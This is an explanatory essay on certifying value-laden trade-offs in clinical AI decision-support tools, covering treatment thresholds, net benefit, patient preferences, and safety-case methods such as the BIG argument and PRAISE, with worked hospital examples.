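# Certifying context-dependent trade-offs in AI decision-support systems

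## What does it mean to certify a trade-off in advance?

A decision-support system is software that recommends, ranks or scores options for a person who makes the final decision. Doctors use these systems to estimate a patient's risk of disease, pick out scans that need a second look and compare treatments. Some judges see a defendant's predicted risk of reoffending before deciding on pretrial release, and lenders see the predicted chance that an applicant will repay. The software may be an equation short enough to print on a card or a large language model, which is a program trained on a vast body of text to generate text.

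Much of the advice involves a trade-off, giving up some of one good to get more of another. Anticoagulants, for example, prevent dangerous blood clots but also cause bleeding, which can kill. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues use them as a test case in *The threshold model revisited* (2018). For the first three months or so after a clot, almost every patient should take the drug. After that, whether to continue depends on how likely another clot is, how likely a bleed is, and how much worse the patient thinks one would be than the other. This trade-off is context-dependent, meaning that the right balance differs with the case.

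A hospital that buys such software would like to know beforehand that it strikes the balance acceptably. The hospital wants assurance, which is justified confidence that a system has a stated property, given to others through argument and evidence. In safety engineering, the argument often takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Certification is a narrower and more formal process in which a competent body finds, before use, that a system meets stated requirements for a stated use. According to *AI Certification*, a review of existing schemes, certification is meant to reduce an imbalance of information, since the developer knows how it built the system and the buyer mostly does not. The review also describes two common failures, in which holders display the certification symbol without doing what it stands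 for, or the scheme misses its founders' goal.

Requirements are easiest to check where there is a ground truth, an agreed correct answer to compare outputs with. For example, the equation for estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) uses a blood test to estimate how fast the kidneys filter. Clinicians can also measure the rate directly, though this is harder, and *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) treats the measured rate as the gold standard. But doctors also use an eGFR cut-off to decide who is eligible for a transplant, and laboratory measurements can't determine where that cut-off should be.

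The word "acceptably" raises a similar problem. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defines AI safety as "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI", and adds that someone has to decide to whom the risk is acceptable, and given what other considerations. Habli regards acceptability as a social matter in which the people affected, or representatives they trust, need a real say. A certificate for a trade-off would therefore have to show both that the system does what its developer states and that the people who bear the consequences have reason to accept it.

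### Why the right answer varies

Yu and colleagues describe two boys whose doctors are considering growth hormone. One is eight years old, shorter than 97% of boys his age, with almost no hormone response on testing and a mutation in the gene for the hormone. Treating him is uncontroversial. The other is fourteen and has stayed at the 10th percentile for height. He has no known mutation, his bone development is not delayed, and his hormone level peaks at 8. Software with the right measurements could tell the two boys apart.

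People still disagree about the fourteen-year-old even when the facts are fixed. He may feel that even a chance of two extra centimetres is worth the effort. His endocrinologist may weigh two years of daily injections, with rare adverse effects, against a gain that could be zero. The payer may take a third view. Rules and resources also vary by place. American practice counts a peak above 10 as normal, while many other countries use 7, so a result of 8 is too low in the United States but normal in those countries. A ward with one free ventilator cannot follow the policy of a ward with twenty.

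A certifier can handle the first and last of these with fairly ordinary methods. If the facts vary, the developer needs better inputs and the tester needs more cases. If the rules vary, someone can write them down, and the certificate can name the country or hospital to which it applies. Differences in values are harder, because outcome data cannot show that the boy is wrong about his two centimetres. The causes are also hard to separate in practice. When a clinician overrides the software, the reason may be a fact the software lacks or a preference the patient has just expressed. The review *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, on AI in women's reproductive health, recommends recording and analysing overrides partly to find out which it was.

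### Where a system holds the trade-off

A trade-off made in advance is most visible in a threshold. American doctors can use the National Cancer Institute's breast cancer risk tool to estimate a woman's five-year risk, and a guideline from the American Society of Clinical Oncology recommends considering preventive drugs when that risk is above 1.66%. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, give this as a typical case of combining a prediction with a cut-off. The 1.66% threshold reflects a judgement about how much harm from the drug is worth accepting to prevent one cancer.

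Other systems add up scores. A rule for allocating ventilators might give points for the chance of survival, the years a survivor can expect to live, quality of life and dependants. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* lists these among the considerations that such a rule has to balance, along with more contentious ones such as responsibility for one's own illness. The weight given to each consideration determines the trade-off. Writing the weights into software at least lets others see them, which they can't do when a consultant weighs the considerations mentally.

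In reinforcement learning, designers set the trade-off through a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome. An algorithm then searches for the treatment policy that collects the most reward. Researchers have built treatment recommenders this way for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Suppose the designers award points for survival and none for avoiding side effects. The resulting policy will recommend treatments with any side effects short of death for the smallest gain in survival, even though nobody wrote that rule explicitly. A reader can inspect the reward function in a minute and still have little idea what the policy will recommend.

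Language models have no such line to inspect. Their makers first train them to predict text, then use human feedback to adjust them towards the kinds of answers people rank higher. Yu and colleagues report that about 40 people provided this feedback for InstructGPT, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. None of them specified how much side effects should count against survival. Yet such a model has a default recommendation for the fourteen-year-old, and a prompt that casts the model as the insurer or the parents can change it. In Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions*, Isaac Kohane, one of Yu's co-authors, argues that training on human feedback matters more ethically than the biased datasets that have drawn most of the scrutiny, because it shapes whose perspective the system puts first.

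### Thresholds and net benefit

For a choice between treating and not treating, the weighing reduces to one number. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived it in 1975, and Djulbegovic and colleagues set out the reasoning. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, compared with leaving that person untreated. Let H be the harm of treating someone who does not have it. If the probability of disease is p, treatment brings B with probability p and H with probability 1 − p. Treating is better on average when pB is larger than (1 − p)H, and the two are equal at

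t = H / (H + B)

This t is the threshold probability, the risk above which acting is better than not acting. It depends only on the ratio of H to B.

If H is 1 and B is 9 for one patient, the threshold is 1/10, or 0.10. For another patient, who dreads the treatment more and expects less from it, H is 3 and B is 7, so the threshold is 0.30. Suppose the software reports a 20% risk for each of them, and both accept that estimate. For the first patient, the expected benefit of treatment is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 and the expected harm is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so treating is better. For the second, the expected benefit is 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 and the expected harm is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, so not treating is better.

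People rarely think in exactly these units, but they do use similar ones. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a urologist who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. That is a threshold of 10%, or odds of one to nine, so the urologist considers missing such a cancer nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. A patient with school-age children might want a lower threshold, while an older man who dislikes invasive procedures might want a higher one.

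For treatments that prevent an event in people already at risk, Djulbegovic and colleagues separate the part of the threshold that trials can settle from the part that they cannot. Their threshold is v × h / r, where h is the chance that the treatment causes serious harm, r is the proportion by which it cuts the risk of the event, and v is how bad the patient considers that harm relative to the event. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that reduces heart attacks by 10% and gives 1% of people a serious side effect. If the two outcomes are equally bad, v is 1 and the threshold is 0.01/0.10, or 10%. Someone who thinks the side effect is twice as bad should take the drug only if their risk of a heart attack is at least 20%. A certifier can check h and r against the evidence, but can check v only with the patient.

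Published thresholds often come without an explanation of how they were calculated. Many guidelines on blood clots classify a five-year recurrence risk above 30% as high and 3% or less as low, but Djulbegovic and colleagues could not tell how those figures were calculated. Dominitz and Manski object more generally that clinicians tend to apply one conventional threshold to all patients, even though the best threshold differs between kinds of patient.

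The threshold also gives a way to score a tool. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, reasoned that the threshold at which a patient would accept treatment reveals how that patient weighs a false alarm against a miss. From this they derived a measure, net benefit:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of people assessed, TP is the number the tool flags correctly, and FP is the number it flags wrongly. The last fraction equals H/B and converts false positives into an equivalent loss of true positives.

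Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 people and flags 280, of whom 80 have the disease and 200 do not. At a threshold of 0.10, a false positive counts one-ninth as much as a true positive, so net benefit is 0.080 − 0.200 × 1/9, or about +0.058. This is equivalent to finding 58 cases in every 1,000 people with no false alarms. At a threshold of 0.30, a false positive counts three-sevenths as much as a true positive, so net benefit is 0.080 − 0.200 × 3/7, or about −0.006, which is slightly worse than treating nobody. The tool and its error rates are the same in both calculations, so whether it helps or harms depends on how much weight false positives are given.

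*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that net benefit is positive exactly when the proportion of flagged people who have the disease exceeds the threshold. In the example, that proportion is 80 out of 280, or about 29%, so net benefit is positive at a threshold of 0.10 and negative at 0.30. Certifiers might heed Hoessly's warning that net benefit becomes arbitrary if nobody has tied the threshold to the real harms and benefits of the action.

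The tool in the example flags the same 280 people under both weighings because the developer built in a cut-off and the tool displays only the flag. If it displayed each person's probability, the second patient's doctor could apply a threshold of 0.30 and act on fewer people. Hoessly cites a result that makes this option attractive. A model is well calibrated if, among the people to whom it assigns a risk of 20%, about 20% have the disease, and likewise for every other figure. Decisions that follow such a model will in expectation do no worse than treating everyone or treating no one, whatever the threshold. So a certifying body could check calibration without judging which weighing is right, at least where the decision is a yes or no that depends on a single uncertain event.

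This solution is limited because real models are seldom calibrated for every kind of patient. Dominitz and Manski study what happens when the model's basic form is wrong. They calculate the maximum regret, where regret is the chance of choosing the worse treatment multiplied by the welfare lost by choosing it. With a correct model, unlimited data and the right thresholds, maximum regret is zero. With a faulty model, thresholds that would have been right for a correct one can be wrong. Faulty models often did badly in their computations, but well-chosen thresholds brought regret close to zero in many cases where the researchers could assume that risk rises steadily with the patient characteristic. If a body certifies the predictor but leaves someone else to pick the threshold, it has therefore examined only part of what produces the advice.

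Vickers and colleagues propose recommending a model if it has the highest net benefit across the whole range of reasonable preferences, which avoids having to pick one threshold. In their hypothetical prostate example, the model beats the alternatives except at thresholds below 2 or 3%, and they consider it unreasonable to require a risk above 20% before accepting a biopsy. One finding then applies to nearly every reasonable patient, provided people can agree on the range. Guidance on medical AI now calls for some evidence of this type. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 measures and lists a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit, among the few that are essential to report.

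A good score does not prove that acting on the advice helps anyone. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* cites a trial in ovarian cancer in which doctors started chemotherapy early because a blood marker had risen. The marker detected relapse sooner, but the patients did not live longer.

### The argument over patients' values

If two patients with the same risk should get different advice, it seems the software must take account of how they differ. Kathleen Creel, an ethicist, and co-authors argued this in a commentary in *Nature Medicine*. According to a summary by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, patients differ in how they weigh a needless procedure against a missed illness, and AI should put the patient's values first. One obvious way to do this is for the software to show the raw probability and leave the threshold to doctor and patient. Another is for it to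 take in the patient's attitudes, perhaps through a questionnaire like those investment advisers use, and work out a recommendation for that person.

Critics of fixed weightings objected to IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sorted cancer treatments into green, amber and red groups and ranked them by disease-free survival. Some people with a terminal illness would choose comfort over another round of chemotherapy, so the ranking was wrong for them. Patients could discuss it with their doctors, but critics argued that patients' values would then enter only as a reaction to someone else's ranking, and that a value judgement on a screen is easy to mistake for a finding. They saw a risk that medicine would return to paternalism, with the computer taking over the role doctors once had.

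One reply is that this confuses advice with decisions. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, quoted by DataEthics, holds that respect for autonomy requires involving patients in the decision but not in the evidence-based advice that comes before it. On this view, a default is enough in practice if the developer publishes it and the clinician can override it. There is some evidence that clinicians still exercise their own judgment. Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues, in *Determinants of Physicians’ Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm*, found that an algorithm's risk estimates influenced how likely physicians thought cancer was and whom they referred, but did not displace the physicians' own values about missing a cancer or referring too many people.

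The reply seems sound for systems that show the risk estimate and weak for systems that show only a recommendation. If the screen shows a risk of 20% and a default threshold of 10%, a patient whose threshold is 30% can see that the recommendation to treat does not fit, and will lose nothing by declining it. If the screen shows only "treat", nobody in the room knows whether the risk was 12% or 90%, so the patient can't compare it with their own threshold. The physicians whom Kostopoulou and colleagues studied had a risk estimate, so their steadiness is evidence about the first kind of system. They were also applying their own values, which may differ from the patient's.

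Advocates of full tailoring grant most of its difficulties. Some patients have no settled preference, or would rather not say, so the software still needs a sensible default. Many have never heard of overdiagnosis, the discovery of disease that would never have troubled them. The established methods for measuring preferences are laborious. In the standard gamble, an interviewer offers a choice between some years in poor health for certain and a gamble that gives the same number of years in normal health with probability p and death otherwise. The interviewer then varies p until the person has no preference. Yu and colleagues note that answers to such questions change with the framing. But a system that takes values as an input would in one respect be easier to certify than one that hides them, because a tester can enter H = 3 and B = 7 and check that the recommendation changes at 0.30. Someone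 would also have to provide assurance that the questionnaire found the right H and B.

### Metrics and values

Some trade-offs in the technical literature are of a different kind, and it is a mistake to read them immediately as conflicts between values. Engineers often report that making a model fairer or easier to interpret reduces its accuracy. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, explains this formally by comparing two sets of models that a developer could choose: those whose error is within a small margin of the best, and those that satisfy the extra condition, such as equal error rates across groups. If no model is in both sets, meeting the condition reduces accuracy. If some model is in both, the loss may be close to zero, and Fazelpour warns against assuming a loss before checking.

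Even if a trade-off does lower a model's score on a metric, it may not worsen the outcome people care about. Fazelpour gives three reasons. The first is validity, since accuracy on a test set measures agreement with a label that may be a poor stand-in for that outcome. Yu and colleagues mention a study of knee X-rays in which a deep learning model picked up features that radiologists' standard severity grades missed. The model's reading accounted for more of the gap in reported pain between Black and white patients than those grades did. A model that faithfully copied the radiologists would have scored well on accuracy but missed some of the causes of the pain. Second, a model is one component among others. A slightly less accurate model whose workings a doctor can follow may lead to better decisions if the doctor catches more of its errors. Third, the effects of using a model unfold over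 time, so a loss on today's data may not last.

Fazelpour says plainly that value conflicts remain despite all this. The kidney equation required a trade-off between accuracy and equity. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting eGFR for whether a patient was Black. The adjustment was meant to improve accuracy against the measured rate, which is about as good a ground truth as medicine offers. Hospitals objected that it delayed Black patients' eligibility for transplants and treated race as biology, and a national task force recommended a new equation without race to balance performance against equity. Fazelpour's lesson for certifiers is more modest: a chart in which fairness rises as accuracy falls describes some models on some data, and the certifying body still has to find out what happens to decisions and patients once people use one of those models.

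### What a certificate could cover

A certifier might confirm that a system that makes trade-offs stays within stated bounds. It might find, for example, that the software gives no advice about children, or that using the software is better than treating everyone or treating no one at every treatment threshold from 3% to 20%. People can agree on these bounds even if they disagree about the right balance within them.

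A certificate might instead describe typical behaviour. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels*, an article in the health-management press, reports a proposal for a "Values In the Model" label, which would publish how a tool responds to a library of short cases whose answers depend on values. A hospital could learn from the label that a model tends to agree with most insurers and disagree with most patients. That is useful to a buyer, but a tendency across the cases does not establish what the model will recommend for the next patient.

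A certificate could instead cover the process, including who chose the threshold, whom they consulted, what happens to the record of overrides, and who can change the setting. However, a careful process can still produce a poor threshold. *AI Certification* found that existing schemes concentrate on systems, individuals and organisations and neglect the management of processes. It also advises building schemes around governance criteria that will outlast the current technology.

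The most ambitious certificate would cover every judgement the system makes. The certifying body would have to establish before use that the system will strike the right balance for every person it advises. This would require knowing the ratio of H to B for patients nobody has met yet.

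## How does a safety case argue that a trade-off is acceptable?

Engineers in other fields also have to approve systems before they know every situation those systems will meet, and in Britain they have often used a safety case to do so. The nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965 in response to a 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, the railways after a fire at King's Cross station and a crash at Clapham, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

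Regulators used to write technical requirements and check that companies met them. *Assuring AI safety* (Kaas and Habli, 2024) describes two problems with this approach. Companies concentrated on meeting the requirements instead of understanding their risks, and the requirements lagged behind the technology and held it back. Under the newer approach, the regulator sets a goal, and the company chooses how to meet it and argues that it has done so. The company usually knows its system best, but it also has the most to gain from approval.

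Machine learning has strengthened the case for standards that set goals. In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022) look at industrial safety standards that assign each safety function a level and list the precautions for that level. At the strictest level, a function may fail at most about once in 10,000 uses. Models trained on data commonly misclassify between one case in ten and one in a thousand, even after developers have taken many of the usual precautions. Adler and Klaes therefore doubt that anyone can simply add precautions for AI to the existing lists, and they want developers to argue for their choice of precautions in each case. Trade-offs raise a similar difficulty, because a standard can't list the right balance for every situation.

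### A small example

Many safety cases use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language that researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. The safety case's author starts with the main claim, called the goal, and chooses a strategy for arguing it. The strategy breaks the goal into smaller goals, and the author continues until evidence can support each one directly. *Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) describes a six-step method in which the author also has to state the basis for each claim and strategy. Much of that information goes into boxes marked "context".

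Suppose a hospital wants software to rank patients who are waiting for a hip replacement. At present it operates in order of arrival. The software would score patients on need, meaning pain and lost mobility, and on expected benefit, meaning how much surgery is likely to help them. The two scores would count equally. One branch of the safety case might look like this:

- Goal: the software is acceptably safe for ordering the list at this hospital.
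- Context: the patients are adults waiting for a first hip replacement, a surgeon approves every list, and "acceptably safe" means that each hazard stays within its agreed limit.
- Strategy: argue over each hazard (a condition that can lead to harm) in turn.
- Smaller goal: the software puts at least 95% of patients whose joint is failing quickly in the top tenth of the list.
- Evidence: in the records of 2,000 past patients, it did so for 48 of the 50 whose joints failed quickly.

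The evidence gives good but defeasible support, meaning a new fact could overturn it. For instance, the hospital might discover that a new scanner produces images the software reads badly.

The evidence also doesn't justify the 95% limit. The limit involves a trade-off, because a higher one would catch more failing joints but would probably also make some patients wait behind others who are in less pain and whose joints only look as if they are failing. A careful author would justify the choice of limit in GSN's separate element for justifications. If the author enters 95% as context instead, a reviewer can confirm that 48 out of 50 is enough without considering whether 95% was the right figure.

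### The BIG argument

Habli and colleagues try to prevent this by putting an argument about values at the top of the safety case. Their BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument weighs safety against other concerns such as privacy and equity, connects the ethical claims to the technical ones, and keeps to established safety practice. It has an ethical layer, a system layer and a layer for the AI model.

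The ethical layer contains the claim that deploying the system is acceptable to the people it affects. Below it, the system layer covers the software together with its users and surroundings. Its author identifies hazards and turns them into requirements to argue that the system is safe in the conditions it was built for and remains safe if it leaves them.

One example is a satellite that looks for wildfires. Its designers required it to identify 95% of the active fires that its instrument captures in the area of interest, and to raise no more false alarms than the existing alert service, which averaged 52 a month. Together these requirements set a trade-off between missed fires and wasted journeys by fire crews. Habli and colleagues leave it to a separate confidence argument to justify that the requirements are sufficient.

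The description of the surroundings has to cover what people actually do. In intensive care, the standard procedure requires a written prescription before a nurse starts an infusion. In an emergency, a nurse may start the drug at once on the understanding that the doctor will write the prescription later. Software that required an electronic prescription first would follow the procedure but prevent an adjustment that some patients need.

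In the layer for the model, the developer argues that the model meets the requirements from the layer above. For a single-purpose model, such as one that recommends doses in sepsis, developers can use a method called AMLAS to argue this from the data and tests. For a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, they argue either that the model cannot produce the unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk enough. A reviewer should be able to trace a figure in a model test up to the harm it concerns and to the people who would suffer it. In the hip example, the developer would then need a defence of the 95% that those patients could accept.

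### PRAISE and the justice argument

*A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) provides the ethical layer. Under its pattern, PRAISE, a system is ethically acceptable if the people affected "could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it". Four principles from medical ethics organise the argument: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (doing no unjustified harm), respect for human autonomy, and justice. A fifth, transparency, supports the others by making the evidence and the developer's decisions visible. The paper illustrates the pattern with an imaginary robo-taxi service.

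The team makes a table for each of the first three principles. For beneficence, it lists every group that the system should help, the kind of benefit each group gets, how likely that benefit is and how much it matters to them. Porter and colleagues want evidence for these benefits, and they quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's rule that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". The table for non-maleficence lists residual risks, the risks that remain after the developer has put controls in place. The autonomy table records whether the system nudges or misleads people, whether it acts on features of the situation that they would endorse, and whether they can consent to it or stop it.

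The justice argument combines the three tables. Its main claim is that benefits, tolerable residual risks and tolerable limits on autonomy are equitably distributed among everyone affected. An equitable distribution need not be equal, since it should account for existing injustices. Porter and colleagues support the claim in three steps.

Porter and colleagues begin by ruling out certain combinations of roles. No group may bear only risk, any group that bears risk for minimal benefit must be compensated, and nobody who bears risk may have their autonomy unduly constrained. The robo-taxis would fail this step if pedestrians gained nothing from them, or if taxi drivers lost their jobs without meaningful compensation. Porter and colleagues' working assumption is that deployment would be unacceptable if the developer can't remove such a combination.

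Next, the team checks that the system will not entrench existing inequalities. The taxis might be convenient for most passengers but inaccessible to disabled ones. They might also leave poorer residents with a longer journey to find affordable transport.

PRAISE uses reflective equilibrium to address the trade-offs that remain. The philosopher John Rawls made this procedure famous as a way of working out principles of justice. A person starts with judgements about particular cases and with general principles, and where they conflict, revises one or the other until they fit together. In PRAISE, a group of specialists and affected people or their representatives does this. They compare their intuitions about the three tables with ethical principles and with technical, financial and legal facts, and they propose changes to the system. They reach equilibrium when nobody would have to make an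 unpalatable compromise to endorse the result.

### The justice argument for a waiting list

Suppose, for example, that the hospital replays its past referrals, using the hip software to set the surgery dates. The number of operations is fixed, so an earlier date for one patient means a later date for another. Of the 2,000 patients, 1,700 would have waited 3 weeks less on average, and 300 would have waited 17 weeks more. Most of the 300 are over 80 and have other illnesses. They are in great pain, but surgery would help them less than it would help younger patients.

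| Claim | What evidence can fill in | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Patients benefit | 1,700 people wait 3 weeks less | How much 3 weeks of pain matters |
| Residual risk is tolerable | 300 people wait 17 weeks more, and some fall or stop walking meanwhile | How many such outcomes are tolerable |
| Limits on autonomy are tolerable | Whether patients know about the score and can ask for a review | Whether a review is enough when nobody can opt out of the queue |
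| No group bears only risk | Who moves down the list, by age, illness and district | Who counts as a group, and what counts as compensation |
| Inequality does not become entrenched | Waiting times and errors in rich and poor districts | Which differences are unfair |
| The remaining trade-off is acceptable | How waits change if need counts for more | Whether need and benefit should count equally |

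Whether any group bears only risk depends on how the hospital divides up its patients. If all the patients form one group, the group gains, because operations go sooner to the people they help most. If patients over 80 with other illnesses form their own group, that group bears only risk and the software fails the test. If the 300 patients who moved down the queue count as a group, no reordering of a fixed queue could pass. Porter and colleagues want developers to work with stakeholders to identify all the credible risk-bearing groups. This should stop a hospital from using an average to hide the risk to its oldest patients, though it doesn't settle how finely to divide people. Burr and Leslie favour involving those affected even earlier, while the structure of the argument is still open.

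The hospital could respond by limiting the extra wait to 6 weeks and offering those patients a pain clinic in the meantime. The limit would reduce the other 1,700 patients' gain from 3 weeks to about 1. The hospital can get both figures from data, but it still has to decide whether the exchange is worthwhile.

Statistics on inequality leave a similar gap, because they cannot settle which measure of fairness matters. *Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) describes the dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Reporters at ProPublica showed that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Its defenders replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Each side had a recognised measure of fairness and a figure to support it. The hip software could likewise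 predict the benefit of surgery equally well in every district and still rank people from poor districts lower, because they have more illnesses.

### Can reflective equilibrium give a pass or a fail?

The rule on combinations of roles can produce a fail. For the final step, Porter and colleagues describe success but give no rule for a deadlock. Presumably, a deadlock would leave the main claim unsupported, so the hospital should not deploy the software.

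A pass is harder to interpret. Porter and colleagues define acceptability by what people could *reasonably* reject, which they distinguish from what people actually reject. One panel member might hold out for selfish reasons, while another might agree because they are tired and the surgeons seem confident. Agreement is therefore evidence that the trade-off is acceptable, and the strength of that evidence depends on who took part and how freely they spoke. Porter and colleagues recommend adequate representation for the most vulnerable groups and an independent participant, such as an ethicist. They consider asking everyone to reason as if they did not know their own position in society (Rawls's "veil of ignorance"), but think this is less workable than holding people to a shared aim.

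Two fair panels can reach different results after equally careful discussion. One might set a limit of 6 extra weeks and another a limit of 12 because they began with different intuitions, and the method has no further test for choosing between them.

A certifier can check the record of the discussion and the conditions attached to the agreement. In the robo-taxi example, the conditions include publishing air-quality data, reviewing the service if air quality falls below an agreed threshold, and retraining or redeploying taxi drivers. An inspector could pass or fail each of these, and could do the same with the hospital's limit and its pain clinic. The resulting approval would apply to a policy for the list as a whole. It would not show that the policy treats each patient correctly. For example, the next patient might be the only carer for a disabled husband, and the panel might not have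 considered such a case.

### A first real use

*Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) applies PRAISE to Dora, an automated system that telephones NHS patients, for example after cataract surgery, and identifies those who need to speak to a clinician. Some parts of the argument were easy to support. In one study, Dora's recommendations had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 86% compared with those of an ophthalmologist who did not know Dora's decisions. In routine use, 445 of the 742 patients who completed a call no longer needed an appointment. Patients who could not use Dora, perhaps because they did not speak English, seemed at first to lose out, but they might still gain from the extra capacity, since follow-up times in one clinic fell from six weeks towards a target of three or four.

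The claims about clinicians were much less certain. Dora might relieve them of dull calls, or it might leave them with only difficult cases and exhaust them sooner. Individual clinicians had little say in whether to use it, yet they might be blamed when it went wrong. They could also do little to intervene once the calls had begun, and giving them more control would lose some of the benefit of calling 80 patients at once. The team found no clearly unacceptable combination of roles, but only by assuming that these limits on autonomy were not "undue", which was still an open question.

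The workshops did identify a neglected group, which counts in the method's favour. However, the participants were the paper's authors, who worked either at the University of York or for Dora's developer. They were still planning workshops with a wider range of stakeholders, so these interim findings don't show whether frontline clinicians or patients would endorse the distribution.

### Arguing that a system is no worse

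A developer can avoid much of this by arguing that the new system is at least as good as the old one. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a reusable template for such arguments in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. They reviewed 112 studies and found that many comparative safety claims did not define an acceptable threshold or show whether anyone had validated the older system. Their template organises a case into claims, arguments and evidence, with patterns for common problems such as decisions that have no agreed correct answer.

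They tried this pattern on a government system for evaluating tenders (companies' bids for public contracts). Two officials normally score each bid on criteria such as compliance, value for money and risk, and they resolve differences by discussion or through a third person. In the pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of the two officials. The developers gave it the bid and the scoring rules and asked for a structured assessment. They did not train it on past decisions, because that would have inflated its agreement with the officials.

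The team tested both arrangements on 200 synthetic tenders. Pairs of humans were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and pairs of one human and the AI 2.8% of the time. Lee and colleagues define the marginal risk as

MR = R(AI + human) − R(human + human) = 2.8% − 3.0% = −0.2%

They also set a 5% limit on inconsistency and reported that the new arrangement stayed below it with 95% confidence. They concluded that the government could safely adopt the arrangement.

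The figures do not fully support this conclusion. A difference of 0.2% is less than half a tender in 200. The paper also uses the same symbol for the difference between the two arrangements and for the new arrangement's own rate, and compares the 2.8% rate, not the difference, with the 5% limit. By that test, a pair that disagreed 4.9% of the time would pass despite being considerably less consistent than two humans. To show that the new arrangement is "no worse", the test would have to limit the difference.

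Consistency is also a weak measure of whether a decision is good, because an AI and an official who both overvalue cheap bids will agree closely. Lee and colleagues claim that the new process is at least as "safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one, but the numbers in their argument measure only inconsistency. They left the normative part of the argument undeveloped because procurement policy had already accepted the human process as the standard. That is reasonable if the old balance between price and risk was properly authorised. The same reasoning would have been a poor defence of the race-adjusted kidney equation, which was also accepted practice.

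### Objections to safety cases

In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan, and the review that followed warned that safety cases can become paperwork that does little for safety. Habli and colleagues accept this danger but reply that a safety case is a way of thinking about risk, with the document as its record. This describes good practice well, but a certifier mostly sees the document. A more practical remedy, which Adler and Klaes take from a standard for autonomous vehicles, is to attach a measurable indicator to each claim and keep checking it after deployment. The hospital could count the patients whose extra wait exceeds 6 weeks. This is uncommon so far. Lee and colleagues found that at most a tenth of the studies they reviewed linked claims to monitoring in use.

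Another worry is confirmation bias, because a team whose job is to argue that its software is safe may notice supporting evidence more readily than evidence against. Lee and colleagues see this risk when engineers explain a failure and then argue that they have fixed its cause, unless someone cross-checks the explanation. Burr and Leslie defend safety cases by pointing out that a written argument gives internal critics and outside auditors specific claims to challenge. However, critics can challenge only the parts they can read. According to Adler and Klaes, companies want to protect their intellectual property, and hiding part of a case makes it harder for others to find counterarguments.

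There is also little evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Habli and colleagues report this criticism, citing the safety engineer Nancy Leveson among others, and accept that industries adopted the method because it seemed sensible rather than because anyone had shown that it worked. Kaas and Habli observe that safety cases arrived together with more proactive safety management and a stronger safety culture, so it is hard to tell which of them caused any improvement.

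Some researchers have tried to express the strength of a safety case as a number. If this worked, a regulator could set a minimum score. Adler and Klaes cite a review that found "no plausible justification for relying on one of these techniques" when deciding which critical systems to deploy. They discussed how to judge safety cases with experts from industry, accident insurers and standards bodies at a workshop for ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI. The participants found no objective criteria that would ensure different auditors reach the same verdict on the same case, and an existing framework for assessing safety cases didn't define when to accept one.

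Adler and Klaes suggest that regulators could fix the first steps of the argument and its main claims, and that researchers could agree on a standard structure for the rest. This should help a good deal with the factual branches of a case, since two auditors using the same structure ought to agree on whether 48 out of 50 exceeds 95%. They could still disagree about whether a pain clinic compensates an 84-year-old for a longer wait, and the shared structure would only make it easier to see where they disagree.

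### Knowledge or belief?

Kaas and Habli argue that when a developer completes a proper safety case and declares the system safe, the developer is claiming to know this, not only to believe it. The knowledge is fallible, since the system may turn out to be unsafe. On their account, a true belief counts as knowledge if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs, such as reading and understanding good test results.

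This account makes the thin evidence for safety cases more important. If the process behind a safety case is reliable, the developer may know that the system is safe even though nobody has measured that reliability. A certifier needs more, because it has to justify the claim to other people. Without a record of how often such arguments have turned out to be right, a sceptical hospital has some reason to treat the developer's claim as a well-supported belief rather than as knowledge.

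Kaas and Habli also hold that a safety claim is descriptive. An engineer who calls a lift safe because its cables can bear a hundred times the load is reporting a fact about the cables. Someone who replies that the cables should bear a thousand times the load is disputing the requirement. People made the value judgements earlier, when they set the threshold for "safe enough".

For the hip software, this is right once the panel has chosen a weighting and a limit. It is less convincing for advice on whether to stay on anticoagulants, where the right threshold differs between patients. There, a safety case could establish that the software applies a threshold correctly, but not that the threshold suits the patient.

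## What did safety assessments of clinical systems establish?

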